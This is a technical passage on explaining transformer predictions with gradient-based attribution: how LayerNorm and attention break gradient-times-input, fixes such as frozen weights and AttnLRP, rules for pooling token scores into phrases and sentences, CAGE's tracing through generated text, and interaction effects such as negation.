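$$g_t \cdot x_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}_t}\; h_t \cdot y_t$$

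Every token's score before the LayerNorm should be close to zero. These scores rank the tokens in the same order as the scores after the LayerNorm only if the token embeddings have similar variances, because halving a token's variance roughly doubles its score before the LayerNorm relative to its score after. Rounding errors could also be as large as the small scores that remain, since 32-bit numbers carry only about seven significant digits.

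Multiplying the gradient by the token embedding alone avoids the tiny numbers, but it makes a word's score almost exactly the negative of the combined score for its position and segment. This is because the token, position and segment embeddings share one gradient, so their three dot products must add up to nearly zero. A word would then look important because its position counted against the prediction.

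This may partly explain why gradient-times-input does poorly on BERT in tests where the important words are known. Gradient norms avoid this cancellation because a gradient can be large even when it is almost perpendicular to the embedding. Taking the scores just after the first LayerNorm would also avoid the collapse, though later LayerNorms would still affect the scores. In GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, normalisation sits inside each block, and a bypass called a residual connection carries the original embedding past it to later layers, so the argument for near-zero scores does not apply.

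### Attention heads

The other trouble comes from attention. An attention head computes a weighted average of token vectors for each position *j*, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over matching scores $q_{ij}$, which measure how well token *i* fits what position *j* is looking for. A token vector thus has two effects: it supplies content to the average, and it helps to set the weights. Ali and colleagues show that the second effect adds a covariance term to the total:

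$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $x'_j$ is the vector at the query position, and the covariance measures whether tokens with higher matching scores also have larger components.

A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Two tokens have the one-number vectors 1 and 0, the looking position has the vector 1, and each matching score is the token's number times the looking position's number. The softmax of 1 and 0 gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the head outputs 0.731. Gradient-times-input gives the first token 0.928, the second token 0, and the looking position 0.197. The total is about 1.12, more than 1.5 times the output. The excess of 0.39 is twice the covariance of 0.197.

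Because matching scores depend on the token vectors, the covariance will rarely be zero. It also differs between heads, so the explanation overstates the contribution of some heads and understates that of others, which can change the ranking of tokens.

For a small enough model we can see both effects in a single formula. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a text classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. With one head, the gradient for token *t* is

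$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\,(v_t - \bar v)\; W_k^{\top} q$$

The embedding is $e_t$, the attention weight is $\alpha_t$, and $v_t = W_v e_t$ is the content the token supplies. The average content is $\bar v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$, $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer, and *d* is the length of the query *q* and of the keys $k_t = W_k e_t$ that the head matches against it. Taking the dot product with the embedding gives the gradient-times-input score:

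$$\alpha_t\, W_\ell v_t + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(q \cdot k_t)\; W_\ell\,(v_t - \bar v)$$

The first term, summed over all tokens, equals the model's output exactly. The second term is the token's effect through the attention weights, and its sum is a covariance like the one above. This covariance appears once instead of twice because the query belongs to a separate classification token.

The formula also explains why attention weights are poor substitutes for saliency scores. The weight $\alpha_t$ is always positive, while $W_\ell v_t$ can be negative, or zero if $v_t$ has no effect on the final layer's output. In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, the average and maximum attention weights ranked "popular" highest, unlike all the other methods. Only gradient-times-input and LIME showed negative contributions. Lopardo and colleagues also prove that, for long texts of distinct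 words, LIME's score is about 1.5 times the difference between $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$ and the same quantity for the "unknown word" token that replaces the original. LIME and gradient-times-input therefore both include $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$ in this model, but they add different terms to it. The classifier has no LayerNorm, residual connections or further layers, so none of these formulas applies directly to BERT.

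### Freezing the weights

As a fix, Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when computing the gradient. Both layers are then linear in the token vectors, so gradient-times-input conserves the total score across them. In code, this takes a "detach" command in each place, which leaves the prediction unchanged but stops the gradient from flowing through the detached number. The method is otherwise ordinary gradient-times-input. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, an explanation took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017 because there was less to differentiate.

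In the one-layer model, freezing the attention weights leaves only $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, so a word gets no credit for directing attention elsewhere. If "how high" in a question makes a language model attend to a number, the number can receive relevance for its content, but the question gets no credit for directing attention to it.

With frozen weights, the scores for a sentiment model summed to nearly the model's output, and Ali and colleagues suspect that biases caused the small gaps. The scores from plain gradient-times-input summed to values much further from the output. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, these sums tended to fall as the outputs rose.

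They then tested the rankings on seven text datasets, one molecule dataset and one digit dataset. The activation test starts with a text made entirely of "unknown word" tokens and restores the real tokens from most to least relevant. The result is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The pruning test removes tokens starting with the smallest absolute score and measures how much the logits change, so lower is better. The table compares the methods with attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers.

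| Method | Activation, SST-2 | Activation, IMDB reviews | Pruning, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | 3.97 |
| Attention rollout | .713 | .738 | 2.43 |
| Gradient-times-input | .847 | .920 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights frozen | .855 | .911 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm divisor frozen | .907 | .935 | 1.78 |
| Both frozen | .908 | .939 | 1.56 |

Freezing both the attention weights and LayerNorm gave the best result on all nine datasets in both tests. In the activation test, almost all of the gain came from freezing LayerNorm. Freezing the attention weights alone added .008 on SST-2 and made the result slightly worse on IMDB. Plain gradient-times-input was far better than random order on film reviews, so its ranking was still useful there even though its scores did not sum to the correct total. But on the molecules it did worse than random order in the pruning test, at 2.06 against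 1.95.

The paper also shows heat maps for a positive review sentence that mentions "eastwood". Last-layer attention weights scored the name strongly, while the repaired method scored it weakly and highlighted "best" and "virtues". The second result looks more sensible, but it is evidence only of plausibility. A second demonstration used a public sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The repaired scores showed no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee" and "barry" pushed predictions towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" pushed them towards negative.

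### AttnLRP and language models

*AttnLRP* extends the method to large generative models without freezing attention. Achtibat and colleagues object that freezing it leaves the queries and keys with no relevance, which hides part of the model's computation. Their method freezes only the normalising divisor and also sends relevance through the attention weights.

AttnLRP needs a rule for products because attention multiplies weights by content. For a product *ab*, gradient-times-input gives *ab* to each factor, so the total is 2*ab*, twice what it should be. AttnLRP gives *ab*/2 to each. It treats the softmax as a linear function plus a bias and assigns some relevance to the bias, so relevance to the inputs is not strictly conserved. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax over *N* inputs returns 1/*N* for each even when all the inputs are zero, so some of its output doesn't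 come from the inputs.

Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can make the scores numerically unstable. If a rule assigns relevance to an input that equals zero, the next backward step divides by almost zero. In a question-answering example about Mount Everest, two strictly conserving rules produced scores as large as 10¹⁵ and heat maps that looked like random noise. Scores from AttnLRP and the frozen-attention method stayed between −4 and 4.

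The main comparison used LLaMA 2-7b on film reviews and on next-word prediction for Wikipedia. The metric was the area between the curve from removing the least relevant tokens first and the curve from removing the most relevant first. For question answering with Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, the metric was how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer.

| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
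|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Both frozen (Ali and colleagues) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Plain gradient-times-input did barely better than chance on LLaMA 2, much worse than on the smaller BERT-based classifiers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients in deep models. The frozen-attention method did worse than AttnLRP on Mixtral, which has additional softmax and gating steps, but nearly matched it on Flan-T5. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP and ran these tests themselves. They also acknowledge that the question-answering measure assumes the model relies only on the marked answer, which isn't quite true.

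AttnLRP uses different rules but remains close to gradient-times-input. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) present a simpler and faster way to compute it, as gradient-times-input with a modified gradient. They note that LRP scores add up to the logit only when all the model's biases are zero, so a useful way to test an implementation is to set the biases to zero and check that the scores sum to the logit. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same input-times-modified-gradient form for forecasting transformers.

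Later work has also made the rules easier to apply and put them to other uses. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that automatic differentiation software already keeps, to avoid needing separate code for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer explanations also need to attribute relevance to token positions. *RelP* (2025) uses the propagation rules to estimate the effect of replacing a model's internal activations, as a way to locate the parts responsible for a behaviour. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores, computed while a model is running, to reduce false statements.

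### Whether the scores should have to add up

A method can fail conservation and still rank tokens perfectly, since multiplying every score by one millionth changes the total but not the order. A method can also satisfy conservation without showing which tokens matter more, for example by giving each of 20 tokens one twentieth of the logit.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, consider a less contrived case, the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. If the network computes (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃, AttnLRP's halving rule gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function and both sets of scores add up to 24, but a different input gets the highest score in each. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. Gradient-times-input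 gives each input a score of 24, which matches that effect exactly, but its scores add up to 72, three times the output.

The same paper compared several methods on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the logit changes when one token is masked. The average correlations were:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
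| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients satisfies conservation by design, since its scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. In tests by You et al., however, its scores had no useful correlation with the effects of masking single tokens. Freezing attention did best, and replacing AttnLRP's softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. The tests did not include plain gradient-times-input.

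Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. It gives zero to both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" when either word would suffice. In an experiment by You and colleagues that removed many tokens in order of score, AttnLRP and the frozen-attention method both separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better than leave-one-out. On IMDB their margins were 6.36 and 6.75, against 3.14. A developer has to decide whether to measure the effect of removing one word or to divide the credit among all of them, and requiring conservation only makes sense when dividing credit.

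Even then it doesn't protect against every error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that LRP can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Some researchers also choose a conserving method and then discard the total. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt shaped the code that language models wrote, and found that example code and the instructions attached to it had the most influence. They took the absolute value of each score and normalised the scores for each generated token, so their results no longer add up to any logit, though ranking the parts of a prompt doesn't require that.

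The total matters when claiming that a sentence supplied 30% of a logit, or when comparing scores between two texts. BERT's first LayerNorm, for example, might shrink one token's score a thousandfold and another's two-thousandfold, which would distort both the sums and the order. Conservation is most useful as a diagnostic in such cases. Ali and colleagues traced the loss to LayerNorm by checking the total before and after each layer, and fixing that one layer brought most of the improvement in their activation tests.

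## Pooling token scores into words, phrases and sentences

Finding out whether a whole sentence in a prompt mattered requires combining its tokens' scores, and the rule for combining them can change which sentence ranks highest. Each token's score is usually already pooled from the hundreds of components in its gradient. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean and the L2 norm for that earlier step. Pooling over tokens has separate problems, mainly with long spans and with scores of opposite sign.

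### What each rule measures

In "not a good film", the four words had dot products of 0.70, 0.12, −0.50 and 0.06 for the negative class. Write $s_i$ for these scores, $g_i$ for the gradients, and *S* for a span of *n* tokens. Five common rules then give:

| Rule | Formula | "not" | "not a good" | "not a good film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_{i \in S} s_i$ | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} s_i$ | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
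| Maximum | $\max_{i \in S} s_i$ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_{i \in S} \lvert s_i \rvert$ | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Norm of the joined gradients | $\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i \rVert_2^2}$ | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

The sum has the clearest meaning. If every embedding in the span changes by some small $\Delta_i$, the output changes by about $\sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta_i$, because first-order effects add. Setting all the embeddings in the span to zero gives

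$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ zeroed}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} g_i \cdot x_i$$

Replacing "not a good" with zero vectors would lower the negative logit by an estimated 0.32. "Not" alone scores 0.70, more than the whole phrase, because the phrase also includes "good", which counts against the negative class. The estimate misses any effect the words have only in combination, which is a serious omission for negation.

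A span's token scores can sum to nearly zero because they are all small or because large positive and negative scores cancel. Summing the absolute values distinguishes these cases but no longer shows which class the span supports.

The mean instead measures how strongly a typical token in the span supports the output. It is useful for comparing sentences of different lengths, but it dilutes a single decisive word in a long sentence. It also can't exceed the highest token score in the span, so a search for the best phrase of any length will always end at a single token. In a search by sum, any token with a positive score improves the span, so the best run in our example is "not a", at 0.82.

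Taking the maximum gives a span the score of its most supportive token. Positive and negative scores don't cancel, but the maximum ignores strong negative scores. "Good film" gets 0.06, from "film", although "good" has a score of −0.50. Longer spans are also more likely to contain a high score by chance.

How much length matters depends on whether the scores have signs. Suppose a sentence has 40 tokens whose scores are pure noise, each randomly 0.02 or −0.02. The signed sum will typically be around 0.13 in size, because most of the noise cancels. The sum of absolute values is always 0.80, which would rank the sentence above "not". If all 40 scores instead reflect real contributions of +0.02, the signed sum is also 0.80, and the high rank may be deserved, since deleting the sentence would remove 40 small contributions.

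### Why norms shouldn't be summed

A gradient norm measures sensitivity at one token, in the direction that changes the output fastest, so adding two norms doesn't give the effect of removing two tokens. A span can instead be scored by joining its tokens' gradients into one long vector and taking the norm. Like the single-token norm, this is the largest first-order change in the output per unit of movement, with movement measured across all the span's embeddings together.

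Summing the norms instead lets every token move by a full unit, so a longer span is allowed more total movement. For example, 100 tokens whose gradients each have length 0.1 have a summed norm of 10, while their joined norm is 1.0, the same as that of one token with a gradient of length 1.0. The joined norm still grows with the square root of the span's length when the gradients are equally long. Neither score ever falls when a token is added to the span, so neither can pick out a phrase from a text without some limit on length.

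The software that Tenney and colleagues built for debugging prompts sums token scores for both gradient-times-input and the L2 norm. Users can group tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs, or define their own units with a search pattern. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments may look more important than they are, partly because a large coloured block attracts attention and partly because their scores are sums over more tokens. They don't think this is a major problem in practice, since stopwords and punctuation did not get high scores in their case studies and the important segments were still easy to spot. But a bias towards length would also give very short segments low scores, so the low scores don't rule out such a bias.

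Length matters less when the spans are about equally long. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, asked which worked example in a prompt had shown a language model the correct rule. They summed the token scores in each example, using both gradient norms and dot products, and also tried taking the maximum. In most of their tasks the examples follow a fixed template, such as four letters and an answer, so the sum and the mean would rank them almost identically. In one task, however, the examples turn "aa" into "aaaa" or "vvv" into "vvvvv", and summed norms could favour the longer ones. Summed L1 norms still often beat integrated gradients and attention weights across the study's tasks, so a pooling rule with a weak justification can give useful rankings.

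### Joining word pieces

Even a single word needs pooling if the tokenizer splits it. Suppose "unwatchable" is split into "un", "watch" and "able", with dot products of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, while "bad" is one token with a score of 0.4. "Unwatchable" ranks first with a sum of 0.6 but second with a mean of 0.2, only because the tokenizer split it. The sum is the natural choice for signed dot products because it estimates the effect of deleting the whole word. Summed norms, however, favour rare words and names, which tokenizers tend to split into more pieces.

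*DePass* (2025), which computes token scores by splitting up the forward pass instead of using gradients, reports that a word's score can be spread across its pieces. It suggests keeping the pieces' scores separate in some cases, because a high score on one piece may mark the part that triggers the model's memory of the whole word. The raw scores add up exactly to the logit, and summing them within each word preserves that total, while taking their mean or maximum does not.

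An alternative is to treat each word as one unit from the start. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared the two approaches for methods that alter parts of the input. Pooling fine-grained scores into words did not make them more reliable, although averaging should smooth out small variations. Agreement between scores never rose above 0.6. Altering whole words worked much better on tasks that depend on words. The study covers recorded speech, where a word spans many short slices, so the gap may be smaller for text, where most words have only a few tokens.

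### Scoring a whole sentence at once

Denil and colleagues avoided pooling word scores by building a network that has a vector for every sentence. Its lower part is a convolutional network that processes one sentence at a time. It slides six filters, each five words wide, along the word embeddings and keeps the four largest values from each filter. A sentence of any length therefore becomes 24 numbers, which the tanh function squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. The upper part processes these sentence vectors the same way and classifies the document.

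The derivation for sentences copies the one for words, with a dictionary of every possible sentence in place of the vocabulary. Nobody could store such a dictionary, but nobody has to, because the lower network computes the one entry that is needed. If $e_i$ is the embedding of sentence *i* and $h_i$ is the gradient that backpropagation delivers to it, the derivative with respect to the sentence is

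$$h_i \cdot e_i$$

This applies gradient-times-input to the sentence embedding instead of the word embeddings. The result can differ a lot from the sum of the word scores. The two would be equal if doubling the word embeddings doubled the sentence embedding, by the same argument that makes scores add up in a ReLU network without biases. But tanh levels off, so when a filter's output is 2, tanh returns 0.96 and has a slope of only 0.07. At the sentence embedding, that component contributes 0.96 times its gradient. Its contributions to the word scores add up to only 0.07 × 2, or 0.14, times the same gradient (assuming no bias). A sentence that strongly activates its filters can therefore have weak word scores.

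Denil and colleagues trained the network on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and used it to extract the highest-scoring sentences from 25,000 others. Because they had no human judgements about which sentences should be extracted, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, on full reviews and measured how often it could tell from the extracts whether a review was positive or negative. They compared their network's extracts with randomly chosen sentences and with extracts from a shallow network that adds up word vectors. The table shows the naive Bayes classifier's accuracy in percent.

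| Sentences kept | Convolutional network | Shallow network | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 82.74 | 81.98 | 79.79 |
| Up to 33% | 82.72 | 80.39 | 76.72 |
| Up to 25% | 82.94 | 80.18 | 74.87 |
| Up to 20% | 82.84 | 79.70 | 73.20 |
| 5 | 83.12 | 82.26 | 80.02 |
| 4 | 82.91 | 81.92 | 79.05 |
| 3 | 82.59 | 81.48 | 77.15 |
| 2 | 81.71 | 80.39 | 74.48 |

The classifier reached 83.04% accuracy on full reviews, so discarding at least four fifths of the sentences barely reduced its accuracy. Keeping only the first and last sentences, a common rule of thumb, gave 68.62%, which was worse than keeping two random sentences. Many reviews open with a plot summary or an account of where the reviewer saw the film, and Denil and colleagues report that their network consistently learned to skip such passages.

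The shallow network gives a rough idea of how summed word scores perform. It applies logistic regression to a sum of word vectors, so a sentence's score is the sum of its words' dot products, up to a factor that all sentences share. It did worse than the other network at every setting, but the two differ in much more than pooling, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from scoring sentences directly.

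The test also provides little evidence about faithfulness. A different classifier labelled the extracts, and any method that finds opinionated sentences would do well, even one that ignored what the convolutional network relied on. Denil and colleagues did show that the scores are good enough for extracting sentences that express the verdict, which was their purpose.

Most modern language models have no separate vector for each input sentence, so this approach can't be applied to them directly. To score sentences, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) splits the prompt and the response into sentences, converts them to vectors with a separate pre-trained model, and learns from observed outputs how compatible each prompt sentence is with each response sentence. This requires no token scores or access to the language model's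 gradients. However, the scores describe a substitute model, which may connect the sentences differently from the language model.

### Phrases with gaps

The words that decide a prediction aren't always next to each other. In "no evidence of infection", a hospital classifier needs "no" and "infection" together, and the words between them matter less. *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2021) used skipgrams, which are sequences of words that keep their order but may leave gaps. *Synthetic dataset to explain and evaluate rules learned by RNNs* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2019) presented an earlier version of the method and compared scoring rules.

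The method has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency score for each word.
2. Give each skipgram the mean score of its words, and collect the top skipgrams.
3. For each document, record whether a skipgram raised the output probability, lowered it, or was absent.
4. Feed these records to a rule-learning algorithm, which produces a list of if-then rules that imitates the classifier.

The third step keeps only the sign of each score. One resulting rule predicts "non-septic" when "infection" has a negative effect, and it held in 2,899 of 2,985 cases. Another predicts sepsis when "infection" and "tachypnea" (fast breathing) both have positive effects, and it held in 1,263 of 1,285. On test documents, the full rule lists reproduced the classifiers' predictions with a score above 0.9 out of 1.

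Taking the mean makes skipgrams of different lengths comparable, but it handles negation badly if the scores keep their signs. In our film example, "not … good" gets (0.70 − 0.50)/2 = 0.10, while "not … film" gets 0.38 and "not a" gets 0.41. A reader would choose "not … good", but it ranks last of the three. With absolute values it would rank first, at 0.60.

Sushil and colleagues compared scoring rules on single words, so their comparison is about pooling over embedding dimensions, not over tokens. They assembled 17-sentence documents from hospital records. A document counted as septic if it contained an un-negated mention of infection and at least two un-negated signs, such as fast breathing or abnormal temperature. They therefore knew that the label depended on these keywords and any negation markers attached to them. If a document had seven such words, they took the seven words with the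 largest absolute scores and counted how many matched. Five matches would give 71.4%.

They tested four LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, with layers and embeddings of 50 or 100 numbers. "Component sum" is the sum of the gradient's components. It ranks words in the same order as the gradient mean.

| LSTM size, embedding size | Classifier's F-score | L2 norm | Component sum | Dot product |
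|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 0.97 | 17.8% | 13.7% | 26.0% |
| 100, 50 | 0.96 | 23.7% | 21.5% | 35.4% |
| 50, 100 | 0.92 | 38.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| 50, 50 | 0.92 | 26.5% | 25.1% | 36.1% |

The dot product did clearly best with all four networks, and the component sum always came last, as one might expect of a score that depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. All the numbers are low, though, and the best classifier has the lowest. Sushil and colleagues noticed that its gradients were smaller and more spread out, and wondered whether it had generalised better. Another possible reason is that the answer key marks more words than a network needs. Each document has sentences for six signs, but two signs are enough for the label, and a negated infection is enough on its own. A network could therefore classify every document correctly without using all the marked words, and a faithful map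 would then score lower.

### Pooling over generated text

When a model generates an answer, saliency scores can be pooled over the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 50, a saliency method can produce 50,000 scores, one for each pair of prompt and answer tokens. Finding which prompt sentence produced the answer requires pooling over the tokens in each sentence and the tokens in the answer.

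For gradient-times-input, pooling over the answer by summing is easy, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With the summed log-probability as the target, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, one backward pass gives each prompt token the total of its dot products over all output tokens. With $g_i^{(t)}$ as the gradient of output token *t*'s log-probability, the score of a prompt sentence *S* for the whole answer is

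$$\sum_{t} \sum_{i \in S} g_i^{(t)} \cdot x_i$$

and the order of the two sums makes no difference. The paper also leaves out punctuation and formatting markers when it scores the prompt, to reduce noise. Gradient norms again behave differently. If a prompt token makes the third output word more likely and the seventh less likely, its two gradients may cancel in the summed target, whereas norms computed separately and then added would give it a high score.

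Output words may not all deserve equal weight. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes averaging scores over the output words, but warns that scores for function words such as "the" and "is" are often far larger than those for nouns and verbs, so it recommends normalising the scores for each output word first. This stops "the" from dominating, but still gives it as much weight as any other word. With a summed log-probability, by contrast, words that the model is almost certain of add little to the total because their gradients are tiny. That seems right for the diner who received a quiche recommendation, since the interesting part of "it's worth trying" is the choice to recommend at all.

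When a model generates an answer, the words it has already written are also part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a translation that ends in "Le chien est noir". Scores for "noir" may concentrate on "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely. That correctly explains what predicted the token, but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from should be pointed to "black" in the prompt. The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating scores on generated text as if they explained the prompt's influence. It recommends stating what the scores are supposed to explain and, for questions about the prompt, assigning scores only to prompt tokens.

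### Tracing influence through earlier sentences

Restricting the scores to the prompt can lose information when a model reasons in steps. For example, a maths answer may depend on an intermediate result that the model wrote earlier, which depended on a number in the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use "row attribution" for the usual practice of deleting the scores on generated text and summing the rest. Their alternative, CAGE, traces influence back through the generated text.

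CAGE starts from the full table of scores between tokens, which any attribution method can supply. It divides the prompt and the answer into sentences, then scores each pair of sentences by averaging the scores of all token pairs between them. Finally, it sets negative averages to zero and rescales each row so that the influences on a generated sentence add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes G1 and then G2. These are the rescaled scores, with invented numbers:

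| | P1 | P2 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on G1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Influence on G2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution explains G2 with the scores 0.1 and 0.3, so P2 looks more important. CAGE hands on the 0.6 that belongs to G1 in proportion to G1's own sources. P1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and P2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. For longer chains, with *A* as the table of rescaled scores, the total influence is

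$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where each power of *A* adds paths with one more step. The series ends because influence only runs forward in time. To explain several generated sentences together, CAGE adds up their rows.

Averaging over blocks divides each total score by the lengths of both the generated sentence and the source sentence. Rescaling cancels the length of the generated sentence, which is the same across its row, but not the length of the source sentence. If two prompt sentences have the same total score but one has 5 tokens and the other has 20, the short one gets 80% of the credit and the long one gets 20%. Summing would give them half each. The perturbation method that Walker and Ewetz tested avoids this problem because it replaces whole sentences and so needs no pooling over tokens.

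They tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using five attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not plain gradient-times-input. In the deletion test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked how quickly the probability of the original answer fell. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets, which involved listing facts from the prompt and answering questions about several documents.

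The abstract's larger figure, average gains of up to 40%, comes from a different test. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table shows some of the results, where higher coverage and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Coverage, maths, Llama 3 3B | Coverage, maths, Llama 3 8B | Deletion, maths, Llama 3 8B | Deletion, documents, Llama 3 8B |
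|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, row attribution | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.474 |
| Integrated gradients, CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| Perturbation, row attribution | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.285 | 0.341 |
| Perturbation, CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.221 | 0.307 |

Across all four models, coverage rose by about 90% on average with perturbation but only about 4% with integrated gradients, the closer relative of gradient-times-input. The coverage measure is also easy to satisfy. In the paper's illustrated example, every second sentence is irrelevant, so a map that scored all sentences equally would have perfect coverage, because each relevant sentence would get at least half of its equal share. CAGE tends to spread credit more evenly, so some of its gain may come from that alone. The deletion results are better evidence because a uniform map gives no order in which to remove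 sentences.

Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because signs flip and magnitudes explode when CAGE multiplies scores along a path. They report that the version with clipping and rescaling works best. It clearly does with perturbation on Qwen 3 8B, where its deletion score was 0.186, against 0.212 without rescaling and 0.214 without either step. With integrated gradients weighted by attention, the corresponding scores hardly differ (0.351, 0.346 and 0.354). Because of the clipping, CAGE can't show that a sentence counted against an answer, which a signed sum of dot products can.

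Passing credit along in fixed proportions is a strong assumption, and Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. In the example with two prompt sentences, G2 might depend only on the one number in G1 that came from P2, yet CAGE would still assign 90% of G1's credit to P1. Similarly, in the translation example, credit passed from "noir" to "chien" would go back to "dog" instead of "black".

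## When a phrase matters more or less than the sum of its words

Summing token scores works badly for negation, since "not" does little except change the effect of another word.

### The "not good" example

Let *n* equal 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *g* do the same for "good". Suppose a classifier computes its positive score as

$$f = g - 2ng$$

An empty text scores 0, "not" alone scores 0, "good" alone scores 1, and "not good" scores −1. With both words present, the derivative with respect to *n* is −2*g* = −2, and the derivative with respect to *g* is 1 − 2*n* = −1. Both inputs equal 1, so gradient-times-input gives "not" −2 and "good" −1, a total of −3. But removing both words raises the output from −1 to 0, so the phrase contributed −1.

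Each score is correct for its own word. Removing "not" would raise the output by 2, and removing "good" would raise it by 1. Their sum is wrong because it counts the effect of the negation, −2*ng*, twice, once in each score.

The second derivatives account for the gap exactly. For a function with no terms above second order, such as this one, the Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x) - f(0) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} x_i x_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

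The table of second derivatives is called the Hessian. Its only nonzero entry here is the mixed derivative, −2, which appears twice in the double sum, once for each order of the two words. Half the sum is therefore −2, and −3 − (−2) = −1, the true effect of the phrase.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also restores the total. With both inputs at *t* on the way from 0 to 1, the slope for "not" is −2*t*, which averages −1, and the slope for "good" is 1 − 2*t*, which averages 0. The scores add up to −1. The zero for "good" is an average of slopes that run from +1, where the word still raises the output, to −1, where "not" has reversed its effect. A developer who sees only the zero might conclude that the word had no effect.

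A phrase can also matter more than the sum of its words. In the earlier example with a ceiling, "dreadful" and "unwatchable" each scored 0, but removing both lowered the output by 1. The Hessian correction misses this effect because the function is flat around the input, so its second derivatives are zero too. The correction is also incomplete when three words interact. In the earlier product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the scores sum to 72 and the second-order term is 72, so the corrected estimate is 0, which is closer to 24 than the original 72 but still a bad estimate.

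### Scoring a phrase apart from its context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, argue that phrase scores should be non-additive and context independent. Non-additivity means a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores, and context independence means the score stays the same when the words around the phrase change.

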